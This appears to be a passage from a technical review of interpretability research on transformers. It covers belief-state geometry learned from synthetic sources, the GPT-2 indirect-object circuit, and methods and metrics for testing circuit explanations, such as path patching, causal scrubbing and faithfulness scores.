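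The absence of the geometry from the final layer fits the theory, because that layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities, so the network can drop other distinctions before it. The meaning of the concatenated result is less clear. Each component of a transformer reads the residual stream at its own layer, so no component at that position reads the whole concatenated vector. Attention heads at later positions can read different pieces of it in different layers, which may be enough. But on this evidence the belief state is spread through the network, and an explanation of how the network uses it would have to identify which component reads which piece.

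The longer vector also gives the probe more parameters to fit, and the process allows fewer than 1,300 different contexts in a ten-token window, so the probe could overfit more easily. Shai and colleagues report the shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3, but they show that the probe's error for Random-Random-XOR falls as training lowers the loss. Overfitting alone would not explain this, because a probe on an untrained network of the same size has just as many parameters.

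### Sources without a finite hidden Markov model

According to Simplex, the belief geometry in the Mess3 experiments is a triangle because the hidden states of a hidden Markov model are mutually exclusive, so each state has its own corner and the points in between represent uncertainty about the state. Generalised hidden Markov models do not require mutually exclusive states. Riechers and colleagues tested whether networks also learn the belief geometry of sources that only these models can describe with finitely many dimensions.

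Their main example is the Bloch Walk, a process with four tokens, 0 to 3. No finite hidden Markov model can generate it, but a single qubit can. A qubit is the smallest unit of quantum memory, and its state is a point in a ball. The Bloch Walk needs only a flat disc through the centre of that ball, so two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, describe the belief. With the settings in the experiment, the next-token probabilities are

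$$p(0),\,p(1) = \tfrac14 \pm 0.069\,v \qquad p(2),\,p(3) = \tfrac14 \pm 0.069\,u$$

The reader's belief starts at the centre, where all four tokens are equally likely. A 0 moves the belief up to $v = 0.27$, and a second 0 moves it to 0.51. From the centre, a 1 moves it down, a 2 to the right and a 3 to the left. Another source, the Moon process, has no finite quantum generator, but a three-dimensional generalised model can produce it. The researchers call such sources post-quantum.

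In these experiments, "quantum" describes the smallest mathematical model of the source, not any physical process. The tokens are ordinary data and the networks run on ordinary hardware. A network can approximate the model because its activations are real numbers up to rounding error. Riechers and colleagues note that such networks are no substitute for a large quantum computer, because the number of dimensions a network needs grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

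The researchers trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on sequences of eight tokens, then fitted a linear probe to the activations of all layers together. As a rival hypothesis, they approximated each source with a model in which only the last three tokens matter. For the Bloch Walk, this approximation has 64 states, which equals the number of dimensions in each layer. In transformers and LSTMs, a common recurrent design, they compared the angles between pairs of belief states in the probe's output with the true angles. The R-squared was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the smallest model of each source, while for the three-token approximations it was 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process.

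This is strong evidence against the idea that the networks simply gave each recent three-token sequence its own direction. Other finite approximations may still be possible, because the researchers tested only this one. The Bloch Walk also has the same weakness as Mess3, because its next-token probabilities determine $u$ and $v$.

A fourth source, called FRDN, has only two tokens, *a* and *b*, so a single number gives the next-token prediction, while the belief state varies in three dimensions. Riechers and colleagues report that all four architectures learned its geometry as well. But this geometry is easy to learn in another respect, because every *a* resets the belief to the same point. After that, the belief depends only on how many *b*s have followed the most recent *a*, and an eight-token window allows at most sixteen different beliefs.

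### Several hidden sources at once

A belief state over many independent things quickly becomes enormous. Five sources with three hidden states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief state varies in 242 dimensions. Someone who instead keeps a separate belief for each source needs only two dimensions apiece, or ten in total. For sources with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states the two counts are

$$\text{joint: } \; d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \; (d_1 - 1) + \cdots + (d_N - 1)$$

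The factored version loses no information as long as the sources, or factors, remain independent of each other given the tokens seen, because the probability of any joint state is then the product of the probabilities of each factor's state.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which version transformers learn. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in parallel. At each step, each process emitted a hidden sub-token, and the researchers gave each of the 432 possible combinations its own token. A start-of-sequence marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The transformer received only these arbitrary numbers, with no indication that token 347, for instance, stood for a particular set of five sub-tokens.

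After training, a linear probe could recover the belief geometry of all five factors. This alone does not distinguish the two hypotheses, because a joint representation also contains the separate beliefs. The researchers therefore counted the dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the final layer's activations. The count was about 100 for an untrained network and 11 for the trained one. By this measure, the factored hypothesis predicts 10 dimensions and the joint hypothesis predicts 135. The joint prediction is lower than the full 242 dimensions of the joint representation because some of them vary very little.

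The main network factored the belief, and its residual stream of 120 entries was too small to hold the full joint belief. Networks with 480 entries also factored it, which suggests that lack of space was not the reason.

To see whether each factor had its own subspace, the researchers varied one of the five factors at a time and held the other four fixed. The dimensions they found for the separate factors added up to 14, while all the data together took up 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. They also found this division in the embedding, before any layer had processed the tokens. In a further experiment, they made each factor's behaviour depend on the output of the factors before it, and the network still ended up using ten dimensions.

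The paper acknowledges that, in all the sources it tests, the belief about each factor corresponds one to one with the probabilities of that factor's next sub-token. The experiments can therefore distinguish a factored representation from a joint one, but not a belief state from a next-token prediction.

The output stage also favours a factored representation, for a reason unrelated to tracking beliefs. When the factors are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five sub-tokens, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per factor. The logits that the final layer has to produce then vary in at most 12 dimensions. This could explain much of the result for independent factors, but it is a less complete explanation for the chain of dependent factors, where the log-probability does not separate as cleanly into one term per factor.

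### Factoring when it costs accuracy

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues next replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which makes the factored belief inaccurate. A token that is very surprising given the reader's belief about one factor is more likely to be noise, so the reader should also give it less weight as evidence about the other four. The beliefs about different factors therefore become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each factor can't represent that correlation.

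At every noise level, up to half of all tokens, the networks' activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that with up to 5 per cent noise, but with more noise they slowly spread into further dimensions, which lowered the loss. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring, strong enough to persist for a while even though it reduced accuracy.

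The order of events is clear, but the preference could arise simply because separate beliefs provide most of the improvement in prediction and training tends to pick up large improvements before small ones. The dimension count would also miss any correlations between factors that a network stored in directions making up less than 5 per cent of the variation.

Recurrent networks only partly matched these results. All of those tested contained linearly readable beliefs about the five factors. A plain recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10, like the transformers, but one with 64 used about 16. LSTMs used extra dimensions even when they had only 32. With 256 dimensions, enough for the whole joint belief, a plain recurrent network was still closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. So factoring is not unique to transformers, though the sharp collapse to the fewest possible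 dimensions may be.

### Longer training

If a network predicts well by tracking beliefs, better predictions should come with a more accurate belief geometry. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, examined this relationship in 16 transformers trained on Mess3 for ten million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment. The excess loss (the loss above the theoretical minimum) and the probe's error both kept falling, each roughly following a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. The fractal also became visibly sharper.

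One transformer trained for 100 million steps behaved differently. After about 50 million, the error of its probe began to rise again, and later it seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact Bayesian beliefs and so converges on something close to them. Suppose that the activations after $n$ steps are $a_n$, that they approach a limit $a^*$, and that the ideal encoding lies a small distance away at $a^* + d$. The squared error is then

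$$\|a_n - (a^* + d)\|^2 = \|a_n - a^*\|^2 - 2\,(a_n - a^*)\cdot d + \|d\|^2$$

Early on, the first term dominates and the error falls steadily. The network may then pass close to the ideal encoding on its way to the limit, which produces a dip in the error. Eventually only $\|d\|^2$ remains. Farrugia-Roberts developed this explanation after seeing the error rise and used it to predict that the error would level off before it did, although a simple version of the model does not fit the data.

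The study establishes a correlation, but Farrugia-Roberts leaves open whether better representations cause better predictions. With Mess3, some correlation is almost unavoidable because the next-token probabilities and the beliefs carry the same information. A similar study of Random-Random-XOR would be more informative. The fit may also be weaker with less artificial data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports an R-squared of at most 0.49 for any single layer.

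### From reading beliefs to changing them

A probe can recover a belief state that the rest of the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the 2024 study never tested whether the directions found by its probes affect the output. The paper tests this on the original Mess3 network, because for the Mess3 source one can calculate the correct prediction for any inserted belief. It reports that probes fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to favour features that fail under intervention. Such a regression can improve its score by putting large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary, whether or not later computation depends on them. A probe can therefore reproduce the fractal almost perfectly and still have found the wrong directions for controlling the network.

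X intervened on his four-state networks by replacing the activations at one position with the average for a chosen hidden state, then comparing the output with the correct prediction for that state. With tokens that clearly reveal the state, inserting the right state's average reduced the divergence from the correct prediction from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting a wrong state's average raised it to 0.938. With tokens that reveal little, the divergence was almost the same for right and wrong states, at 0.022 and 0.023. So the activations influenced the output in a state-specific way where the tokens reveal the state clearly. A probe could not have shown this, because it could read beliefs just as well from an untrained network.

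These interventions inserted certainty about one state, a crude version of a belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a finer test on networks that infer a hidden cause shared by several variables. The researchers added measured amounts of belief along the direction that encodes it, and the predictions for the unobserved variables changed together in close agreement with Bayes' rule.

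## Circuits and the tests a circuit explanation must pass

Changing an encoded belief and observing the network's predictions can show that the network uses the belief, but not which parts computed it or how. A circuit explanation is meant to show this, and researchers have developed separate tests for such explanations.

### A subgraph with a role for each part

A network's computation forms a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, MLPs or single neurons, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of one feeds into the other. Since all components of a transformer share the residual stream, each attention head has an edge to every head and MLP in later layers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write the whole graph as $G = (V, E)$, with nodes $V$ and weighted edges $E$, and define a circuit as a subgraph that performs a coherent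 computation:

$$C = (V_C, E_C), \qquad V_C \subseteq V, \quad E_C \subseteq E$$

A circuit account also gives each part a role, such as "this head finds the earlier copy of the current word". It therefore involves both a sufficiency claim, that the subgraph can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and a role claim, that each part does what the description says. Either claim can be true when the other is false, since a researcher could pick the right heads but misdescribe half of them, or correctly describe every head they pick but leave out an important one.

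Sufficiency is harder to test than it sounds because a circuit's parts take inputs from nodes outside the circuit, and the researcher has to replace those inputs with something. Much of the dispute over circuits is about which replacements to use.

### The two parts of an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, but they only ever act in two pairs. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, then, leaving out a scaling factor,

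$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{output}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices, and the softmax function turns the scores into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The query-key part determines where the head looks. The output-value part determines what it copies from there. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. In an induction head, the query-key part leads from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and the output-value part copies "Sally" into the prediction.

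This split lets researchers test the two parts separately. For example, to test whether a head copies names, they can pass a name's vector through $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding matrix and check whether the same name gets a high score, regardless of where the head attends.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find this name is to list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

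The researchers measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time. They attributed most of this to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Copy "John" from one position back |
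| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Read the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
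| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

The repeated name affects the output through a chain of heads. At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads record that the name has occurred before, and where. At the last word, the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) read this information and write it into the residual stream, which changes the queries of the name movers. These then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy what they attend to. In the copying test described above, the name movers returned the input name among their top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

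The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid the high loss that a confident mistake would cause.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it cannot distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other heads. They introduced path patching to isolate one connection, from a sender head to a receiver:

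1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a variant with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the variant and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
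5. Measure how far the logit difference has moved.

With the final output as the receiver, the researchers found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Using the values of the S-inhibition heads, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and using the keys of the induction heads, they found the previous token heads.

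Path patching can only detect what differs between the two sentences. Both sentences need a name after "gave a drink to", so the parts of the network that compute this have no effect on the measurement and stay outside the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit, they required three things:

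- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness:** removing any set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model should leave them with similar scores, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$ within the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference.

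Testing for completeness shows whether a circuit leaves out redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the model still produces the behaviour and the circuit no longer does.

The indirect-object circuit passed this test when the researchers chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time. But when they searched for the sets that gave the largest gap, they found some where it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit failed. All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, though some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of that original difference.

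A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the negative heads had become less negative. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network, may have made the model robust to the removal of heads.

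Ablation can therefore create a network that behaves differently from the one being explained. Only half of the backup heads resembled name movers before the ablation, so describing the rest as substitutes fits the ablated network better than the intact one.

The 87 per cent also depends on the MLPs, which the circuit leaves out even though its heads need suitable inputs from them to work. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they measured the 87 per cent, and with all MLPs after the first layer removed, the model could not do the task. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted the 30 per cent of MLP neurons that ranked lowest by magnitude. All 26 heads remained in place, but the name movers' contribution changed sign and the model chose the right name only 17.7 per cent of the time.

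### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It checks the claim about what each part does by replacing values that should be interchangeable if the description is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test as two conditions. Performance must not change when two values of a part that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped, or when a supposedly irrelevant part is given any other value it takes on ordinary data.

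Wang and colleagues made swaps of this kind for the duplicate token and induction heads, and the results were consistent with the claim that these heads pass on the position of the first "John" but not the name. When they took the heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell by less than 8 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the positions, it fell by at least 88 per cent of that drop.

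Full causal scrubbing applies such replacements separately along every path from input to output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and at each one a path can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip attention. This gives $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, before counting MLPs or token positions, so researchers usually use weaker tests.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

In causal abstraction, the researcher writes the explanation as a small program, called the high-level model, and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. An interchange intervention then checks one variable:

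1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. In the high-level model, compute the variable on the source, insert it into the run on the base, and note the output.
3. In the network, make the same swap with the activations assigned to that variable.
4. Check that the network's output changes as the high-level model predicts.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues can serve as an example. Suppose the high-level model has one variable, the repeated name, and outputs the other name. The base is the sentence about Mary and John, and the source is the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". Copying the variable's value from the source to the base changes the repeated name to "Mary", so the output should be "John". When the researchers copied the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from source to base, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher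 by almost as much as the logit for "Mary" had been.

Another source sentence shows that this high-level model is too simple. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", so under the model the swap should change nothing, but the logit difference fell to −0.99. The S-inhibition heads also pass on where the repeated name first occurred. That name comes first in the source sentence, but the first name in the base sentence is "Mary", so the swap moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary", the right answer.

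The high-level model therefore needs two variables, and Wang and colleagues tested six combinations of them:

| Signal about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

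Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, while $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name. The swaps showed what information the S-inhibition heads carry and how much each piece affects the output, whereas ablation would have shown only that the heads matter.

Swapping whole heads moves everything those heads carry, so researchers often swap only a subspace of the activations. This is more precise, but it can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this happened.

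### Scores that depend on the method of ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in computing any faithfulness score, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which token positions to ablate, and what replacement values to use. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices.

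When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method for the indirect-object circuit, its score changed from the original 87 per cent. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which they consider the closest match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with ones from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position lowered the scores further.

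Part of this variation has a reasonable explanation, which Miller and colleagues illustrate with a tiny transformer compiled from a program. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", using position information that is the same for every input. Replacing activations with zeros destroys this information, so the connection that carries it belongs in the circuit, but replacing them with activations from another input preserves the information, so the connection can be left out. All three automatic search methods the researchers tested recovered the circuit perfectly when compared with the correct circuit for the type of ablation used.

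Different ablations can define different tasks. A researcher who wants to explain why GPT-2 outputs a name at all should replace activations with zeros, while one who only wants to explain *which* name it outputs can replace them with averages. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the claim is about edges, and stating the ablation procedure exactly.

Scores also varied widely between individual sentences, even under a single fixed method. The circuit greatly overshot the model on some sentences and fell far short on others, so the good average partly reflects errors that cancel. The most extreme percentages probably come from sentences on which the model had almost no preference between the two names, since the score then divides by a number near zero. Miller and colleagues advise reporting the worst case as well as the average.

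### Circuits fitted to narrow prompts

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and about 100 first names. A circuit fitted to such data may describe the templates more than the model. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), earlier work found that circuits generalise poorly to examples chosen to break them.

The indirect-object study partly answers this, because its account predicted a failure outside the templates. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent on the original sentences and 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge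 that people could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit, and that their analysis did not cover some of the ways the S-inhibition heads responded to it.

Some heads also kept their roles outside the templates. On repeated sequences of random tokens, both previous token heads attended mainly to the preceding token, and two of the four induction heads and two of the three duplicate token heads behaved as expected. The role of a single head may therefore generalise better than the whole circuit.

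### Formal hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three requirements into statistical tests, which replace judgements about whether a score is high enough. Under equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. Under independence, the performance of the model with the circuit removed should be unrelated to that of the full model. Under minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

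| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |

These tests are deliberately strict. A circuit that did even very slightly worse than the model on every input would fail equivalence. Shi and colleagues also ran looser tests against random circuits and concluded that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks. But they could remove 20 per cent of the edges from two of the published circuits with little effect.

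The indirect-object circuit met Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion but failed Shi and colleagues'. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues could first remove other heads that might compensate, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, where backups can hide that edge's contribution.

### Benchmarks and the choice between circuits

By 2025 there were many automatic methods for finding circuits, and researchers needed a common way to compare them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks scores methods that find circuits, and the other scores methods that find where a network stores a given variable.

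The best methods for finding circuits estimated each connection's importance or optimised a mask that switches connections on and off. The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn which subspace to swap in an interchange intervention. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, but the resulting features did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark and reports further gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

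Benchmarks of this kind rest on the assumption that a better score means a better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. For the greater-than task, they instead measured how often it gave a valid answer. Among circuits that four automatic methods found for four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

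Most of these mistakes were small. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse by one or two percentage points on average, and some disagreement is inevitable because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. The mistakes could be severe when zeros were used as replacement values. Among edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the worse one had the higher faithfulness score in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and in those pairs it was worse by 25.5 points on average.

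Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered inputs that the circuit's parts receive during the test, because a circuit can score well just by happening to suit those inputs. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the errors, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 per cent of the signal groups was enough. This supports their explanation for those cases, but their measure of which circuit is better also comes from runs with replaced signals, so it is subject to the same distortion.

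In this study, the published indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99 per cent of new prompts. That is compatible with 87 per cent faithfulness, because a circuit can favour the right name by a smaller margin than the model does. The docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 34 per cent.

To address such problems, the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates each circuit in six ways, including whether different samples of data produce the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against another common shortcut, which is to keep all outgoing connections of the chosen components, even those that the search method did not select. This can make a circuit look better than it is.

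### Networks trained to have sparse weights

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each of 20 simple tasks with all other nodes fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss.

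One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One MLP neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second's as its value, which determines what the head copies.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model miss a nested bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than a faithfulness score because it confirmed a prediction about the full model on inputs that were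 not used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully satisfy causal scrubbing. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark.

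Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on other tasks but found that the search could produce mechanisms the model doesn't use. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. In circuits for real tasks, some nodes responded to different inputs than in the full model. For example, one node responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the model.

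Drori also searched for a circuit that chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. These circuits apparently picked the opposite of the second name's gender, which works only when the two names have opposite genders, as they did in the search.

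Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. The criticism applies less directly to the original circuits, because Drori replaced missing activations with zeros and suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing their circuits from the full model severely damaged its performance, and had tested some predictions on the complete model. But a circuit's small size and good performance were not enough to establish that it was sufficient in the intended sense or what its parts did.

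A commenter on Drori's post explained that such circuits can arise when a search is free to remove any nodes from a large network, because it can choose removals whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The commenter suggested also removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. This should expose a circuit that depends on a particular cancellation, since a correct circuit should work whichever of these subsets is removed.

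Circuits built from readable replacements for a network's own parts have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that replacements can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps with the same behaviour. Sparse networks can be studied without such replacements, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so an explanation that fits it on one task may not fit on another.

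## How attention carries out belief updates in a one-layer transformer

A researcher can work out what a network trained on an artificial source should compute before looking at its weights. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues did this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) for Mess3, the three-state source whose belief states form a fractal. They trained single-layer transformers with one or two attention heads and an MLP, and compared the weights and activations with equations derived from Bayes' rule. This is the clearest case of a predictive account and a circuit account describing the same network. The circuit is the whole network, so its sufficiency is hardly in doubt, but claims about what each part does still need evidence.

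Bayesian updating is difficult for a one-layer transformer because each update starts from the belief reached after the previous token, while an attention head reads all the earlier positions at once. Those positions hold only token embeddings when the head reads them, because the model has not yet computed any beliefs.

### A sum in place of a recursion

Piotrowski and colleagues therefore changed the update rule to fit what a head can do. Simplex describes the result as the belief of a reader who may only add up separate contributions from past positions. The reader starts from the stationary belief $\pi$, which for Mess3 is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For each past token, the reader works out how far that token on its own would shift the belief about the *current* state, and then adds up all the shifts:

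$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} \big[\,P(S_i \mid z_j) - \pi\,\big]$$

Here $z_j$ is the token at position $j$, $S_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and $r_i$ is the constrained belief.

Older tokens count for less, because the process may have changed state since. In Mess3 the discount takes a simple form. The matrix of moves between states is

$$T = (1-3x)\,I + x\,J$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. Each shift is a difference between two probability distributions, so its entries add up to zero and $J$ turns it into zero. One step of the process therefore multiplies a shift by $1-3x$ and does nothing else to it. If $c(z)$ is the shift that token $z$ causes on arrival, then

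$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} (1-3x)^{\,i-j}\, c(z_j)$$

The number $1-3x$ is an eigenvalue of $T$, which means that $T$ multiplies certain vectors by $1-3x$. Other sources can have several eigenvalues, and the general formula then has a separate decay rate for each.

Take $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, which makes the factor 0.55. One A moves the belief from equal thirds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so its shift is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). After three As, the constrained belief in the A-state is

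$$0.333 + 0.267 \times (1 + 0.55 + 0.3025) = 0.827$$

The exact rule gives 0.788. The two agree after one token and then drift apart:

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in the A-state | Constrained belief in the A-state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots because it treats every A as equally informative. An exact update is smaller when the token was already likely. The first A raises the exact probability of the A-state by 0.267, while the third raises it by only 0.234, from 0.554.

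The paper also gives a second formula for the shifts, which uses a matrix with each row rescaled to sum to one. This formula gives 0.52 instead of 0.60 after the first A. For Mess3, it shortens every shift by the same factor, so the constrained beliefs form the same shape but smaller.

### What the sum requires of an attention head

An attention head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the vector that the output-value part produces from position $j$. Piotrowski and colleagues assumed that some linear map takes the residual stream after attention to the constrained belief. Matching the two sums term by term, with $v_j$ now standing for its image in the plane of the belief triangle, gives

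$$A_{ij}\, v_j = (1-3x)^{\,i-j}\, c(z_j) \qquad \text{for } i > j$$

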